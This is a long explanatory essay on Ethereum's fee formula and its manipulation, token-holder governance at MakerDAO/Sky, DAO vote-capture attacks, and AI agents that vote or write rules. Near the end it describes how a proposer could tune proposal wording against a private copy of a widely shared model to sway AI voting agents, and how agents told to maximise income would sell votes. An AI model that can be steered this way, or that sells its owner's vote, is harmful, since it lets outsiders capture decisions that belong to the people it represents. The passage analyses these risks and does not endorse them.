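The target is half the maximum gas a block may use. A full block raises the fee by 12.5%, an empty one lowers it by 12.5%, and a half-full one leaves it unchanged. Six full blocks in a row roughly double the fee in 72 seconds, and twenty raise it about tenfold in four minutes.

This growth makes it expensive to flood the network. Roughgarden calculates that filling every block for five minutes would cost about 1.9 ether, Ethereum's currency, if the fee started at 1 gwei (a billionth of an ether) per unit of gas. Filling them for half an hour would cost about 275,000 ether, or $165 million at the time.

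Short surges in demand raise fees less than they did under the auction. In one of Roughgarden's examples, demand doubles for six blocks. With a fixed block size, the price that matches demand to supply would jump at once from 33 to 117 gwei. Under the formula, blocks grow to absorb much of the extra demand, and the fee reaches only 62 gwei by the end of the surge.

### When honest bidding is best

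Suppose the base fee is 100 gwei, a transaction is worth 150 to its sender, and a tip of 1 covers the producer's cost of including it. The sender can set a cap of 150 and a tip of 1, and will pay 101. A lower cap would not reduce the price but might keep the transaction out of a block if the base fee rose, while a higher cap might make the sender pay more than the transaction is worth.

Roughgarden proves that this simple bid is best as long as everyone else bids the same way and all the transactions worth at least 101 fit in one block. If they do not fit, the producer will choose those with the highest tips, so users must again try to outbid one another. In another of Roughgarden's examples, a larger jump in demand keeps this going for five blocks, or about a minute today. Trading bots are probably the users most affected, since they may lose their whole profit by waiting a minute.

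### Why Ethereum destroys the money

The base fee would stop working as a minimum price if it went to the block producer, even though paying the producer for the work might seem fairer. Suppose the fee is 100 gwei and a user will pay only 60. The producer could include the transaction, collect the 100 and secretly return 45. The user would effectively pay 55, which the producer would earn from block space that might otherwise have gone unused. Once everyone made such deals, users would again be bidding against one another in private.

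If Ethereum destroys the 100, the producer has to pay any refund from its own money, so it has no reason to make the deal. Destroying only half the fee would not be a good compromise. Roughgarden expects that the base fee would settle at about twice its usual level, and that producers and users would share the undestroyed half through side deals. Paying the fee to the producers of later blocks would have similar advantages to destroying it.

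Destroying ether makes the remaining ether scarcer, which benefits everyone who holds ether, much as a company's share buyback benefits its remaining shareholders. Block producers lost the fee income that is now destroyed. Roughgarden reports that six of nine producers who answered a questionnaire beforehand said they would not adopt the change under any circumstances.

### What changed after August 2021

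Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Analysis of EIP-1559*, compared transactions just before and after the switch. They recorded when each transaction first reached the network to measure how long it waited for a place in a block. Waiting times fell significantly, even for users who kept the old style of bidding. Prices within the same block became more alike, a sign that fewer users were overpaying. Users who adopted the new style paid less than those who kept the old one.

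Average fees did not fall. Roughgarden had predicted this, because a better way to sell block space does not create more of it. The new rule also had drawbacks. Blocks became larger on average, and Liu and colleagues attribute a rise of about 3% in *forks* to this. A fork occurs when two producers add competing blocks and the network has to discard one. Once the base fee no longer went to producers, a much larger share of their income came from the profits they can make by choosing and ordering transactions, for example by placing their own trade ahead of somebody else's.

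### An unstable fee with a stable average

*Transaction Fees on a Honeymoon*, a 2021 study of the first month, found that block sizes swung sharply. Leonardos, Monnot and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamical Analysis of the EIP-1559 Ethereum Fee Market*, had already shown how this could happen even when demand stays the same. In their example, a block holds up to 1,000 transactions, the target is 500, and 3,000 users want a place in each block. The users value a place at amounts spread evenly between 200 and 230, so exactly 500 of them would pay a fee of 225. But if the fee starts at 100 and climbs, it jumps past 225 and never settles. The table starts at the seventh block.

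| Base fee | Users willing to pay it | Transactions in the block |
|---|---|---|
| 202.7 | 2,727 | 1,000 |
| 228.1 | 193 | 193 |
| 210.6 | 1,943 | 1,000 |
| 236.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 207.3 | 2,272 | 1,000 |
| 233.2 | 0 | 0 |

The users are too similar for a step size of 1/8, which is the same kind of problem as with the car chargers. If a 1% rise in the fee reduces demand by *e* percent, each block multiplies the fee's distance from equilibrium by roughly (1 − *e*/8), so the fee settles only if *e* is below 16, and here it is 45. If the same 3,000 users had values spread evenly between 0 and 270, the equilibrium fee would still be 225, but *e* would be 5 and the fee would settle quickly.

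A smaller step would help in this example, but Leonardos and colleagues prove that for any fixed step size, some pattern of demand makes the fee *chaotic*. Tiny differences in the starting fee then eventually lead to very different paths, so long-range prediction is impossible in practice. Even then, if demand is constant, the fee ends up within 12.5% of its equilibrium and stays there, although blocks may keep swinging between full and empty.

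The average block size can still stay close to the target because the fee cannot rise or fall forever. If the fee climbs too high, blocks empty and it comes back down, and the reverse happens if it drops too low. Over a long period, the increases and decreases must therefore nearly cancel out.

They cancel slightly above the target. A full block multiplies the fee by 9/8 and an empty one by 7/8, so one of each leaves it at 63/64 of its earlier level. If half the blocks were full and half empty, the fee would keep drifting down. For it to stay in the same range, the share *s* of full blocks has to satisfy

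(9/8)^*s* × (7/8)^(1−*s*) = 1,

which gives *s* = 53.1%. The average block is then 6.3% larger than the target. Leonardos, Reijsbergen and colleagues (2022), in *Optimality Despite Chaos in Fee Markets*, prove that this is the largest possible long-run excess, whatever the pattern of demand. In the real data, blocks averaged 2.9% above the target at first, and 2.0% above it after September 2022, when Ethereum changed how it chooses block producers.

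An exponential version of the formula would remove the excess. It multiplies the fee by 9/8 after a full block and divides it by 9/8 after an empty one, so the two cancel exactly. Leonardos and colleagues show that average use then equals the target, even if the fee never settles.

Whether the swings matter depends on which limit the network needs to stay within. The data that Ethereum's computers must store grows with average use, which the formula controls well. But even when average use is on target, a full block can be too large for a computer to process in time. Ethereum guards against this with a separate cap on block size, so it combines a price with a cap, much as a grid operator can with car chargers.

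### Leaving a block empty to lower the fee

Block producers decide what goes into their blocks, so they can manipulate the measurement the formula uses. Roughgarden thought this would take a cartel with more than half of all block production. Its members would also have a reason to cheat, because each could earn more tips by filling its own block while the others kept theirs small.

In *Base Fee Manipulation In Ethereum's EIP-1559 Transaction Fee Mechanism*, Azouvi, Goren and colleagues (2023) show that one large block producer could profit without a cartel. Suppose the base fee is 100 gwei and the usual tip is 4. A producer leaves its block empty, giving up the tips, and the base fee falls to 87.5. If it also makes the next block, it fills that block only to the target. Users can then offer a tip of 14.5 and pay 102 in total, 2 less than before.

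The producer is betting that it will get the next block. In this example, the bet is profitable on average if its share of block production is above 4/14.5, or about 28%. With a share of 30%, it earns an average of 6.2 gwei per unit of gas over a run of its own blocks, compared with 5.7 if it behaves honestly. Azouvi and colleagues note that one entity already had more than 30% of the stake that determines who produces blocks. Producers also learn their turns at least 32 blocks ahead. A producer with a much smaller share could therefore profit when it knows it has two turns in a row, because it no longer has to bet on getting the next block.

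Users could also start the attack. A user who needs at least about a third of a target-size block could bribe the current producer to leave its block empty, then save more than the bribe through the lower fee in the next block.

A step size of 1/16 would raise the threshold in the example from 28% to 48%, but the fee would then respond more slowly to real changes in demand. A plain average of the last two blocks would help the attacker, because an empty block would keep the fee low for longer. Azouvi and colleagues propose an average in which older blocks count for less. In their simulations, this makes the attack much harder to profit from.

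The evidence on whether producers do this is indirect. Stichler (2025), in *Does multi-block MEV exist?*, examined about 4.3 million block slots from September 2022 to May 2024 for signs that firms tried to control several blocks in a row. Specialised firms called builders assemble most blocks and bid to have producers use them. Runs of blocks by the same builder were less common than chance would predict, and builders paid only slightly more for later blocks in a run. Stichler found no sign of deliberate strategies across several blocks. One likely reason is that a builder who sacrifices one block may lose the next to a rival.

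That study did not check for deliberately empty blocks. Average block size cannot show whether producers are using them to manipulate the fee, because other producers fill their blocks when the fee is low, which keeps the long-run average near the target.

### The number that block producers vote on

The formula keeps average gas use near a target of half the *gas limit*, the most gas a block may use. Block producers, not the formula, set that limit. Each producer can raise or lower it by at most about 1/1024 of the previous block's limit. If every producer raised it by the maximum, it would grow 20% in about 187 blocks, or about 37 minutes.

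Each operator of these computers enters the limit they want in their software, which moves the current limit towards that number whenever their turn comes. The limit therefore settles near the median of the operators' choices, weighted by stake. As with the median fee in the five-owner example, operators gain little by exaggerating. But many never change the default setting, so the developers who choose the defaults have much of the influence over the limit.

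The vote on block capacity can affect the fee more than the formula's design does. In Roughgarden's example, doubling capacity lowers the market-clearing price from 117 to 33 gwei. But larger blocks require faster computers and more storage, which may drive out people who run nodes at home.

The limit stood at 30 million when 2025 began and doubled within the year:

- In February, producers raised it to 36 million. The campaign "Pump the Gas", which Eric Conner and Mariano Conti had started in 2024, had pressed for an increase to lower fees. Conner was one of the authors of EIP-1559.
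- In July, they raised it to 45 million, after developers of the main Ethereum programs had tested higher limits together in Berlin.
- In November, they raised it to 60 million, which the developers had made the new default ahead of a December upgrade.

*Price Elasticity of Gas Demand on L1 and L2* (2026) accordingly gives the new target as 30 million, twice the original 15 million.

The next increase has been harder. According to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Gas Proposals Could Affect About 200 Contract Categories*, the limit could rise from 60 million to as much as 200 million. Developers want to combine this with higher gas charges for some operations, including those that add data the network has to keep, since that data could otherwise grow too quickly. But some older programs on Ethereum cannot be changed, and they may fail if an operation takes more gas than their programmers expected. Reviews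 requested by the Ethereum Foundation found about 200 categories of programs that the new charges could affect.

*Ethereum Delays Glamsterdam Hoodi Test, Pausing 200M Gas Aim* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that in October developers postponed a trial of the 200 million limit to investigate one of the new charges. There was no date for the main network. In November, they were still divided over two ways to protect the older programs, according to *Ethereum Split Over Glamsterdam Gas Compatibility Fixes* (Thompson, 2026). A formula for the price of gas cannot settle this dispute, because it is about what a unit of gas should measure.

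### A second fee, and a floor under it

Much of Ethereum's activity now takes place on *layer-2 networks*, which process transactions elsewhere and record the results on Ethereum. Since March 2024, they have been able to store their data in packets called *blobs*, which have their own fee. An exponential formula sets this fee from the number of blobs in recent blocks.

For blobs, developers set the target and the maximum through software upgrades, and producers do not vote. The target started at 3 blobs per block and the maximum at 6. Developers raised them to 6 and 9 in May 2025, 10 and 15 in December, and 14 and 21 in January 2026.

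The blob fee exposed a weakness in the formula that rarely affects the main fee. When layer-2 networks used less than the target, the formula kept cutting the fee, eventually to a billionth of a gwei. The cuts attracted little extra demand because the ordinary gas that the networks pay to record their results was by far the larger part of their bill. When demand surged, the fee was too low to discourage anyone. Even rising 12.5% per block, the fee takes about 176 blocks, or 35 minutes, to climb from a billionth of a gwei to 1 gwei.

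In December 2025, developers added a floor to the blob fee through a proposal called EIP-7918. The fee now stops falling when a unit of blob data costs 1/16 as much as a unit of ordinary gas. A whole blob then costs as much as 8,192 units of gas, so the blob fee remains a noticeable part of the bill. Layer-2 networks pay more in quiet periods as a result, which benefits holders of ether because Ethereum destroys this fee too.

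### What the formula takes out of politics

A formula sets Ethereum's fee from minute to minute, so there is no official or committee to lobby for a lower one. But people still have to decide how much capacity to offer, how much gas each operation takes, who benefits from the revenue and whether the fee needs a floor. These choices affect users' costs and producers' incomes for months or years. Roughgarden called the formula's numbers "somewhat arbitrary" and recommended revisiting them, but Ethereum still uses the step size of 1/8 and the two-to-one ratio between the maximum and the target.

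How binding a fee formula is depends on who can change it. To change the step size on Ethereum, the people who run its computers would have to install an upgrade. Base, a layer-2 network started by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, uses the same kind of formula, but its operator can change both the step size and the ratio through the network's *system config*. Base's users therefore have to trust the operator to show restraint, as well as trusting the formula.

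## Token holders who vote on interest rates and reserves

Base's operator can change its fee formula on its own. At MakerDAO, a lending organisation on Ethereum that renamed itself Sky in 2024, anyone who owns the voting token can help set the main policy parameters. Token holders have voted on interest rates since its first dollar-pegged coin launched in late 2017, making it one of the longest trials of steering an economy by token vote.

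### A dollar coin made from loans

The coin, DAI, is a *stablecoin*, a digital token meant to trade at one dollar. Sky launched a successor, USDS, in 2024, and Sky Ecosystem's *Resources* says that holders can convert either coin into the other at any time, one for one. Borrowers create new coins by taking out loans against accepted collateral, as Markets Media's *S&P Assigns First Credit Rating on DeFi Protocol* (2025) explains. Suppose the rules require $1.50 of ether for each coin. A borrower who locks up ether worth $15,000 can create 10,000 coins and spend them. To get the ether back, the borrower must return 10,000 coins plus interest. If the ether's value falls below the required minimum, a program auctions it to recover the coins.

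Members vote on three numbers in particular. The *borrowing rate*, which MakerDAO called the stability fee, is the yearly interest on these loans. The *savings rate* is the interest holders earn on coins they deposit. The *debt ceiling* caps how many coins borrowers may create against one type of collateral.

The system pays savers from the interest it collects from borrowers and puts the rest into a reserve against bad loans. Once the reserve is large enough, the surplus is used to buy back voting tokens, which tends to raise their price. If losses exceed the reserve, the system creates and sells new voting tokens, which dilutes existing holders' stakes. The economist Viswanath-Natraj found that returns on MKR, MakerDAO's voting token, rose with the surplus, and that each extra million DAI of forced collateral sales was associated with a fall of about 1%. Each MKR gave its owner one vote,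 so the voters had a financial reason to lend carefully. Savers and borrowers had no vote unless they also owned MKR.

### How the rates move the price

Suppose 100 million coins exist. At a price of $1, people want to hold 80 million of them, plus 5 million for each percentage point of the savings rate. For each cent the price falls below $1, they want to hold another 5 million because they expect the price to recover.

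| Savings rate | Coins people want to hold at $1 | Price at which they hold all 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 million | $0.96 |
| 2% | 90 million | $0.98 |
| 4% | 100 million | $1.00 |
| 6% | 110 million | $1.02 |

Raising the borrowing rate reduces the supply of coins, because some borrowers buy coins on the market and return them to close their loans. If borrowers return 2.5 million coins for each percentage point, a four-point increase lifts the price from $0.98 to $1, as would a two-point increase in the savings rate.

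But the two rates affect the voters' income differently. If savers have deposited 60 million coins, raising the savings rate from 2% to 4% costs at least another $1.2 million a year, while raising the borrowing rate usually brings money in. Token holders benefit from the surplus, so they have a reason to stabilize the price by raising the borrowing rate.

The debt ceiling limits supply directly by stopping borrowers from creating more coins, but it can't make anyone return the coins that already exist.

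### The rate rises of 2019

In early 2019, DAI traded below a dollar. There was no savings rate yet, so members relied on the borrowing rate, which stood at 0.5%. They raised it by half a point twice in February. MakerDAO's *Raise the Stability Fee to 3.5%* called the effect negligible and proposed two-point increases, with another if the first had not worked after seven days. In March, MakerDAO's *Governance Poll* proposed a four-point increase, to 7.5%, warned that this might overshoot, and shortened the wait to five days.

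In early May, members voted to raise the rate from 16.5% to 19.5%. DAI was still at $0.97 to $0.98, according to CoinDesk's *DAI Stablecoin's Stability Fee Nears 20% After Latest MakerDAO Vote* (2019). On a members' call on 2 May, two of the foundation's risk analysts said the rises seemed to be working. The next day, MakerDAO's *Executive Vote* (2019) cited "little attributable impact" from earlier rises as a reason for the new one.

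Either view could have been right, because MakerDAO had only one DAI price to watch while ether and a rival stablecoin were moving too. Five or seven days is also a short time to judge a change in yearly interest. A borrower who owed 10,000 DAI paid $50 a year at 0.5% and $1,650 at 16.5%. The step to 19.5% added $25 a month, which hardly matters to someone who borrowed to bet on ether and hopes to make 10% by the end of the month. Like the tax planner in *LLM Economist* that reviewed its results after eight steps, the members may have been judging each rate before people had adjusted to it. On 31 May, MakerDAO asked the members to cut the rate from 17.5% to 16.5%.

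### The auctions of March 2020

On 12 March 2020, ether lost about 40% of its value in a day. Many loans no longer had enough collateral, so the auction program put their ether up for sale and relied on trading bots to bid. Ethereum still sold block space by auction, and fees had jumped, so many bots offered fees too low to get their bids into a block. Others ran out of DAI. Each auction could end ten minutes after the latest bid, so a few bidders won about $8 million of ether with bids of zero.

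This left more than 5 million coins without collateral. MakerDAO covered the gap by creating and selling about 21,000 MKR. Some borrowers lost all their ether, although a normal auction would have returned whatever was left after repaying their debt.

DAI rose above a dollar because borrowers were rushing to buy it to repay their loans. Token holders cut the savings rate to zero, which should have lowered demand, but the price stayed too high and they could not cut the rate further. They then accepted USDC, a coin that a company backs with dollars, as collateral, giving people another way to create DAI.

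The ten-minute limit on bids, which got far less attention than the interest rates, had failed. Members lengthened it to six hours. They also cut the delay between a vote and its effect from 24 hours to 4 so that they could respond faster in an emergency, but this left less time to stop a hostile vote.

### An 8% savings rate

By 2023, the savings rate mainly affected how much DAI people wanted to hold, rather than its price. Since December 2020, MakerDAO had let people swap USDC for DAI and back at one to one, which kept DAI close to a dollar as long as the USDC lasted.

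In August 2023, MakerDAO's members raised the savings rate from about 3% to 8% to attract savers, and deposits soon passed a billion DAI. But large borrowers could still create DAI at about 3.2%. Someone who borrowed a million DAI and deposited it at 8% earned $48,000 a year, which MakerDAO paid from its income. These deposits added no real demand for DAI, because the borrowers had created the DAI they deposited. Within about two weeks, members lowered the savings rate to 5% and raised borrowing rates to close the gap.

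Sky again used a high rate to launch USDS, paying 12.5% and attracting about $3 billion. Despite its title, Vasileva's *Sky governance vote raises savings rate to 8.75%* describes a vote that cut the rate to that level. The savings rate clearly attracts deposits, but it is much harder to tell from the total how many would stay at an ordinary rate.

### Who casts the votes

The rating agency S&P gave Sky a B− in August 2025, a low grade for a borrower that can pay for now but is vulnerable. According to The Defiant's *S&P Sees No Quick Fix for Sky Protocol's Weak Capital and Centralization*, the agency said that co-founder Rune Christensen effectively controlled Sky's votes with only 9% of the tokens because few others voted. That 9% would be a majority by itself only if turnout were below 18%, and at higher turnout Christensen would have needed allies or delegates. S&P also criticised Sky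 because a few large holders accounted for much of its deposits and because its capital ratio of 0.4% left little to absorb losses.

Turnout by itself can be misleading because a few people can control many tokens. In April 2026, a package of changes passed with 6.9 billion SKY in support, according to Sky's *Voting Portal*. That was roughly 30% of the approximately 23 billion SKY, the token that replaced MKR, in existence. But in a November 2024 vote on whether to keep the name Sky, four large voters cast about 98% of the votes.

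Voting power is similarly concentrated in other DAOs. Chainalysis, a company that analyses blockchain data, reported in 2022 that less than 1% of token holders had 90% of the voting power across several major DAOs.

The minimum support for a decision can also be low. A poll in July 2026 needed more "yes" than "no" votes and at least 480 million SKY in favour (Sky, 2026), which is about 2% of all tokens. Votes that change the lending programs have a different safeguard. A new package has to attract more tokens than the one currently in force, and tokens keep counting for the old package until their owners move them. An attacker therefore has to outvote even owners who have stopped paying attention. This protection weakens while supporters are moving their tokens from one package to the next.

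### Decisions handed to delegates and formulas

Sky pays delegates to study proposals and vote with other people's tokens. Since 2025, a small appointed team has also been able to change interest rates within limits that members set.

A formula now sets many debt ceilings at the current debt plus a fixed margin, up to a maximum. If the margin is 50 million coins, the maximum is 500 million and borrowers owe 120 million, the ceiling is 170 million. If they borrow another 40 million, anyone can trigger an increase to 210 million once a waiting period has passed. Normal growth needs no vote, but somebody who finds a way to borrow against worthless collateral can take at most 50 million before the next increase. Another rule, from a 2025 vote published by Sky, adjusts the token rewards for USDS holders so that the rewards yield as much as the savings rate.

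Members still choose the margins and maximums. The April 2026 package changed several of them and also covered monthly payments, staking rewards and permissions for three affiliated organisations. Voters could only accept or reject the whole package, so the people who assembled it had some of the agenda power that the chair had when the pool voted on two fees.

### Loans to the voters

In February 2025, Sky passed an emergency vote on loans against its own voting token. Blockworks' *Emergency Sky proposal sparks governance debate* reports that the vote removed a 5% fee on withdrawing locked tokens, let holders borrow much more against them, and raised the interest rate on these loans from 12% to 20%.

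Christensen said the changes were urgent because a group of investors was planning to take control. A critic known as PaperImperium, whom Christensen had linked to the alleged plan, denied it. Christensen had borrowed heavily on other lending services against his voting tokens, and a forced sale of those tokens would have cost him votes. Under the new terms he could move his debt to Sky, where, as PaperImperium put it, "his collateral can vote". Defenders of the changes pointed to the higher interest rate as evidence that insiders were not favouring themselves. The public evidence doesn't settle whether there was a plot, but either way, one person's private loans had become important to who controlled the organisation.

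Lending against SKY is also risky for Sky itself, much as it would be for a bank to lend against its own shares. If many loans go bad, Sky may have to sell new tokens to cover the losses while the token's price is falling.

The danger became real in late 2026. Depositors had put USDS into a separate pool that lent to people who posted SKY as collateral. Wise (2026), in *Wallet tied to Sky founder borrowed $1M days before his company collapsed*, reports that the pool was paying 13.6% a year and a wallet tied to Christensen had made no repayments on a debt that had grown to $76.6 million by late October. This debt was about half of the pool's loans. The pool effectively ran out of cash on 31 October. On 10 November, depositors withdrew about $14.2 million and only $3,270 was available in a pool of $158 million, according to EconoTimes' *Sky Sets stUSDS Debt Ceiling to Zero After $69.4 Million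 Repayments* (2026).

The high interest rate did not attract enough new deposits or persuade borrowers to repay enough, the two effects it is supposed to have. Potential depositors could see that nobody could withdraw, and interest only made the largest debt harder to repay. At 13.6%, a debt of $77 million grows by more than $10 million a year.

On 30 November, the Sky Frontier Foundation (2026) announced that a group led by the investment firm Galaxy Digital would buy about 3.2 billion SKY voting tokens, roughly 14% of the total, so that the largest loan could be repaid. About $69.4 million went towards repayments. Sky set the pool's debt ceiling to zero, which stopped new loans but left existing ones open. Christensen had sold most of his tokens, according to EconoTimes' *Sky Co-Founder Rune Christensen Repays $69 Million* (2026). Jones (2026), in *Rune Christensen Leaves Sky Board Amid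 Insider Loan Crisis*, reports that Sky also approved a transfer of 25 million USDS to repay debt, and that Christensen left the foundation's board but stayed on as an adviser.

Weeks earlier, a second agency, Moody's, had given Sky a B3 rating, equivalent to S&P's B−, with a stable outlook. The Sky Frontier Foundation had announced the rating in October. S&P had warned about Christensen's influence again the same month, so the concentration was publicly known. Depositors may have thought the interest rate made up for it.

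American banking law places restrictions on a bank's loans to its own directors and large shareholders. Sky could similarly limit any borrower to, say, 10% of a pool, but a borrower with several anonymous wallets could exceed the limit unless Sky checked identities.

Another remedy gives depositors a veto. Lido, a service that pools users' ether to earn rewards from Ethereum, has let its depositors resist token holders' decisions since 2025. If objectors lock up 1% of the deposits, the decision is delayed by at least five more days. If they lock up 10%, decisions stop until the objectors have had the chance to withdraw their money. A right to leave protects depositors much less in a pool like Sky's, where the money is out on loan. A few large depositors could also use a veto to demand favours.

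### Votes borrowed for a few seconds

An attacker who wants control for a moment can use a *flash loan* instead of owning tokens. The borrower takes out and repays this loan within a single blockchain transaction. If the borrower cannot repay, the whole transaction is undone, so lenders can offer huge sums without collateral.

Beanstalk, another stablecoin project, gave votes to people who deposited money in it. In April 2022, an attacker submitted a proposal that would transfer Beanstalk's funds to the attacker. An emergency rule allowed a two-thirds majority to pass a proposal after one day. A day later, the attacker took out about $1 billion in flash loans, deposited the money, received more than two thirds of the votes and passed the proposal. The same transaction emptied the project and repaid the loans. Beanstalk lost about $182 million, of which the attacker kept roughly $76 million.

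Beanstalk's one-day delay failed because it came before the deciding votes. Members could read the proposal during that day, but it had little support and few people examined it closely. A delay after the vote would have given them a day to react to an obviously hostile result. It would also have stopped the attack, because the attacker had to repay the loan at once and would not yet have had the stolen funds.

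MakerDAO had faced a milder case in October 2020, when another project borrowed about 13,000 MKR through a flash loan and used it to help pass a vote in its own favour. MakerDAO then lengthened its waiting period and later stopped voters from locking and withdrawing tokens in the same block. Many DAOs instead count votes by the tokens each person held at an earlier moment. Either rule stops people from voting with flash-loaned tokens, but an attacker can still borrow tokens for longer. At 10% annual interest, borrowing $10 million of tokens overnight costs about $2,740, although the borrower also has to post collateral.

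Locking tokens for years makes this far more expensive. The exchange Curve gives people more votes the longer they lock their tokens, up to four years, which was meant to favor patient individuals. But few people want to lock up their money that long, and this helped a separate service, Convex, become the largest voter. Convex locked tokens permanently, gave their owners a tradable token in return, and collected about half of Curve's votes.

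### A close vote at Compound

The attack on Beanstalk took seconds, but at Compound, a lending service, a large holder used the ordinary voting procedure. In July 2024, a group led by a trader known as Humpy proposed moving 499,000 of Compound's COMP tokens, worth about $24 million, into an investment product it had designed. Two similar proposals had failed, but this one passed by 682,191 votes to 633,636.

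Holders voted about 13% of the 10 million COMP, and the margin was about half a percent of all COMP. Critics called the vote an attack, while the group said it was trying to make COMP more useful to its holders. The group was better organised than the many small holders, as one would expect from Olson's argument.

Compound's waiting period gave the two sides time to negotiate. Within days, Humpy agreed to cancel the transfer in return for a plan to pay 30% of Compound's reserves each year to people who locked up COMP. Paying all holders who take part is much fairer than giving one group control of $24 million. But Humpy still won a concession by threatening the transfer, and the money would come from reserves that protect depositors against bad loans.

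A committee with a veto could have cancelled the proposal without a deal. But the veto would also let a few keyholders cancel any successful vote, including one that threatens their own position. It could be limited to transfers above a certain size, though the committee would still have to decide whether to count several smaller transfers as one large one.

### Votes for sale

Renting votes can be much cheaper than buying tokens. In April 2025, someone paid 5 ether, then worth about $10,000, to use 19.3 million votes in a committee election at Arbitrum, a layer-2 network. The tokens behind those votes were worth about $6.5 million. Their owners had delegated the votes to LobbyFi, a service that openly sells votes and passes most of the money on to them. Since 2021, projects have used similar markets to pay Curve's voters to direct token rewards.

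The price of a vote is low because one vote rarely changes the result. Suppose a proposal would waste $10 million of a DAO's money. A holder with 0.01% of the tokens would lose $1,000 if it passed, but the chance that this holder's vote decides the result may be only 1 in 1,000. The vote is therefore worth $1 to the holder, who gains by selling it for $2. A buyer could rent 60% of the votes from 6,000 such holders for $12,000.

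Some DAOs vote on facts such as market prices, which other programs then rely on. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin points out that taking over such a vote can never cost more than all the DAO's tokens are worth (The Block, *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting*, 2026). At Arbitrum, renting votes cost only about 0.15% of the value of the tokens behind them.

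The group that bought SKY in November 2026 also gained votes. Unlike somebody who rents votes for one decision, it owns tokens that will lose value if it harms Sky.

A DAO could ban vote sales, but it would have trouble detecting private ones. Secret ballots address the problem more directly, because a buyer who cannot check how someone voted has less reason to pay. Buterin favours zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that can show a vote is valid without revealing it. But sellers can still hand over control of their votes beforehand, as LobbyFi's customers do. Secrecy would also have made Sky's conflicts of interest harder to see. Critics could question the February 2025 vote partly because Christensen's loans and many large votes were public.

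### Counting people instead of tokens

Under one person, one vote, a rich holder has no more votes than anyone else. The obvious attack is to pose as many people. Opening a blockchain account is free, so a DAO that gave each account one vote would in effect give the most votes to whoever used software to open the most accounts.

*Quadratic voting* is a compromise that lets people show how strongly they feel. One vote on a question costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and three cost 9. Applied to token holdings, it gives somebody with 10,000 tokens 100 votes, compared with 1 vote for somebody with a single token. That is a large reduction in the rich holder's power, but only if the DAO can recognise the holder:

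| How the holder divides 10,000 tokens | Votes per account | Total votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 account | 100 | 100 |
| 100 accounts | 10 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 accounts | 1 | 10,000 |

A holder who splits tokens across enough accounts again has one vote per token. Smaller holders who do not split their tokens are then worse off than in an ordinary token vote.

Both systems therefore need proof that each voter is a different person. Official documents work well but exclude some people and reveal who the voters are. Iris scans can distinguish people without recording their names, but people can still sell the resulting accounts, and in 2023 journalists reported a black market in these accounts. Proof of identity doesn't stop 6,000 real people from selling their votes for $2 each.

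To give everyone an equal vote, a lender like Sky would also have to decide who counts as "everyone". Depositors would probably vote for high savings rates, and borrowers for low borrowing rates. Token holders at least suffer when losses exceed the reserve, which is the best argument for letting them vote on the reserve.

### AI agents that vote for their owners

Low turnout made several of these votes easier to capture. DL News' *Vitalik Buterin* reports that inactive members have left many DAOs open to hostile takeovers. Buterin blames decision fatigue, in which people vote eagerly in the first month but lose interest when the decisions keep coming every week.

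In February 2026, Buterin proposed that personal AI agents vote for their owners, according to BeTrueCore's *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us*. Each agent would learn its owner's preferences from past actions.

If large holders own 15% of a DAO's tokens and always vote, while small holders own the other 85% but vote with only a tenth of their tokens, the large holders win any disagreement between the two groups by 15% of all tokens to 8.5%. If agents raised the small holders' turnout to half, the small holders would win by 42.5% to 15%. But in a DAO where four holders own 60% of the tokens, those four could together outvote everyone else even at full turnout.

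BeTrueCore, which is developing a rival voting system, objects that an agent has to interpret its owner's values, and argues that people should express their values directly in a secret vote. The worry is reasonable, but BeTrueCore's design would make decision fatigue worse, because it would require seven decisions a day and up to two hours of each participant's time.

Agents would find their owners' values hardest to interpret when a proposal is unfamiliar. The Sky vote of February 2025 raised the interest on loans against voting tokens, but also allowed larger loans. An agent that had learned its owner usually supports cautious lending might approve the package because of the higher rate, even though the larger loans could make Sky less safe.

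Agents that share a model could also make the same mistake. If the holders of 40% of a DAO's tokens voted through copies of one model, a proposer could test hundreds of wordings on a private copy and submit the one it was most likely to vote for. The proposer could then sway a larger bloc than Christensen's 9% without buying or renting any tokens. Using different models would reduce the risk, but most holders would probably keep the default, as many of Ethereum's block producers do when they vote on the gas limit.

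The agents would also make vote markets more efficient. An agent told by its owner to maximise income would calculate that a vote was worth $1 and sell it for $2, and it could do this thousands of times a day. Some owners could forbid this, but others would still sell.

Buterin wants AI to support people's judgement without replacing it completely. An agent could, for example, handle routine votes and ask its owner about any proposal to spend more than 1% of the treasury. Somebody who wanted 5% could then avoid the owner's review by splitting the request into six smaller proposals.

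## AI agents that write and vote on their own rules

An agent that votes on its owner's behalf in a DAO usually chooses among proposals that people have written. Researchers have begun to let agents write the proposals too. In *LLM Economist*, simulated workers could elect the planner that set their taxes but could not write their own laws. In newer experiments, agents can ration a shared resource, tax one another or expel a member.

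### Five agents and a shared lake

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, describes GovSim-SelfGovern, a simulation in which five language-model agents fish the same lake for up to twelve rounds. If the lake holds *S*ₜ tons of fish at the start of round *t* and agent *i* catches *r*ᵢₜ, the next round starts with

*S*ₜ₊₁ = min(*C*ₜ₊₁, 2 × max(0, *S*ₜ − Σ*r*ᵢₜ)),

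where *C*ₜ₊₁ is the most the lake can hold in that round. The fish left in the water double in number, up to the lake's capacity. If a full lake of 100 tons loses 35, the remaining 65 are more than enough to refill it. If it loses 60, it recovers only to 80, and after another catch of 60 it recovers only to 40.

Each agent needs 7 tons a round, so the five need 35. An agent that catches less makes up the difference from its savings, and if it has no savings left it starves and drops out for good. A full lake can supply half its capacity every round without shrinking.

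| Setting | Lake's capacity | Sustainable catch | Agents it can feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 100 | 50 | 7 |
| Duress | Falls from 100 to 65 | 32.5 | 4 |
| Fatal scarcity | Falls from 100 to 56 | 28 | 4 |

Under duress, the surplus from the early rounds is just large enough to keep the fifth agent alive later, provided the agents save it.

After fishing, the agents talk, and each may propose a law as a short Python program. A law can limit catches, set penalties, move resources between agents and a common treasury, or remove a member. Software tests each law on a copy of the game and returns any errors to the agent that wrote it so that it can fix them. The agents then see a one-sentence summary of the law and a list of its immediate effects, and vote. A law that wins a majority runs every round until the agents repeal it.

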